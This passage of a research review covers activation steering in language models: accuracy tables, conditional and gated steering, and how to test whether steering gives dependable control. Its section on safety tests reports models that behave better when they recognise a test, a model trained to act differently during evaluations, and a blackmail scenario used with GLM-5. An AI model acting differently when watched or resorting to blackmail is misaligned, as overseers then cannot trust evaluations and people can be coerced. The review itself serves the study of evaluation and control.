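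Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks, reading each answer in two ways. That gives 12 results per task. In the last column, a gain of 0.5 means that steering removed half of the errors:

| Task | Improved | Unchanged | Worse | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No questions | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
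| High-school exam questions | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Professional exam questions | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The two declines were only 1% of the original accuracy. Steering at a fixed strength with a classifier's weights removed 88% of the errors in the best case, but it removed all of the accuracy in the worst. So MERA is much safer, mainly because it often doesn't steer at all. Its safeguard applies to average accuracy, so some answers can still go from right to wrong. Hedström and colleagues also warn that MERA could impair abilities they didn't test.

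*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) presents another method that adjusts steering strength for each input, and compares it with MERA on reducing toxic text. This method usually preserved more general knowledge than MERA for the same reduction in toxicity, although the two were about equal in Gemma 2 2B when applied to the same basic steering method.

### Steering only when it is likely to help

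Another remedy is to decide for each prompt whether to steer and how strongly. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength when an activation already points in the desired direction. It also uses a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike its training data and turns it off on the most unusual ones. Without the gate, an unfamiliar prompt whose activation points in the undesired direction would be steered strongly. But the gate leaves little or no control on unfamiliar prompts, which may be where a safety measure matters most.

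*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures the benefit of such a condition. It steers three models toward saying that they don't know the answer to a factual question, using a probe to select the questions. The table compares this with steering every question at a strength that has the same cost on other questions:

| Model family | Added abstention on uncertain errors, with the probe | Without the probe |
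|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma | 17 points | 15 points |

The benefit was large in only one model. Detecting a problem also transferred between models better than correcting it. A probe from another model kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance accuracy (by AUROC), while a transferred steering vector achieved 30% to 79% of the target model's own gain.

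The difference is even clearer in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). A linear probe detected one type of failure with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected it. The same probe could still help decide when to withhold an answer, but only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, a cut-off that withheld a fifth of the right answers would withhold only about a third of the wrong ones.

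In generated text, the decision to steer may also come too late. The method in *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng et al., 2025) monitors the model's internal states as it writes and steers when it detects a deviation from the desired behaviour. By then the unwanted words are already part of the input, so the method removes them and generates that part again with steering. This addresses the problem illustrated by Jaca and colleagues' experiment, where one different token changes the rest of the text. Generating part of the text twice takes extra computation.

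### Steering in safety tests

Developers already use steering in safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the part of this assessment in which Anthropic steered against the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also investigated this awareness in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a critical commentary, *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, suppressing the directions that represent it increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The effect therefore varied by type of behaviour, but a higher rate for one type doesn't show how many individual scenarios had less misaligned behaviour, or whether test awareness fell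 in all of them.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method with GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to gentic.news, they steered at all layers at once and used maths and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering hadn't broken the model. Control vectors unrelated to testing changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors for test awareness did. If this result holds, a rise in misbehaviour after steering is not by itself evidence that the model had behaved well because it recognized the test.

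A model whose hidden behaviour is known in advance allows a more direct check of the method. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to recognize evaluations and to use Python type hints only during them. Steering then made it behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a model that acquires evaluation awareness through ordinary training may represent it differently.

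Steering can also have side effects that are hard to predict from its label. In a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Failure First reports that steering toward peaceful and relaxed emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive behaviour. This matters for deployed models too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said it might use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less effective at tasks such as designing training systems for highly capable AI, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later modified this policy.

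### What evidence would show dependable control?

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier criticism that steering evaluations often fail to measure the consistency, size and specificity of effects, and that a common method works less well under stricter tests. In a convincing test, researchers would fix the vector, layer and strength before looking at the test prompts. Those prompts should include new topics, formats and instructions, because results on held-out questions from the same template are weak evidence of how well the vector works in other uses.

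The results should include the share of prompts that moved the wrong way as well as the average. For generated text, measuring that share requires several replies per prompt with and without steering. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts moves the wrong way, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. With 30 prompts, one could only be confident that it is below about 10%. With ten steered and ten unsteered replies per prompt, a test on 300 prompts requires 6,000 replies. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample, so if users might try to defeat the steering, the test should include prompts deliberately reworded to do so.

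To show that the effect is specific, researchers should compare the vector with random and unrelated vectors of the same length, as in the GLM-5 experiment. They should also measure side effects on the same prompts and at the same strength, including changes in accuracy, coherence and refusal of harmful requests. For methods that sometimes abstain, they should report the share of prompts left unsteered, because a method that steers only the easiest tenth of prompts could have no reversals and still provide very little control.
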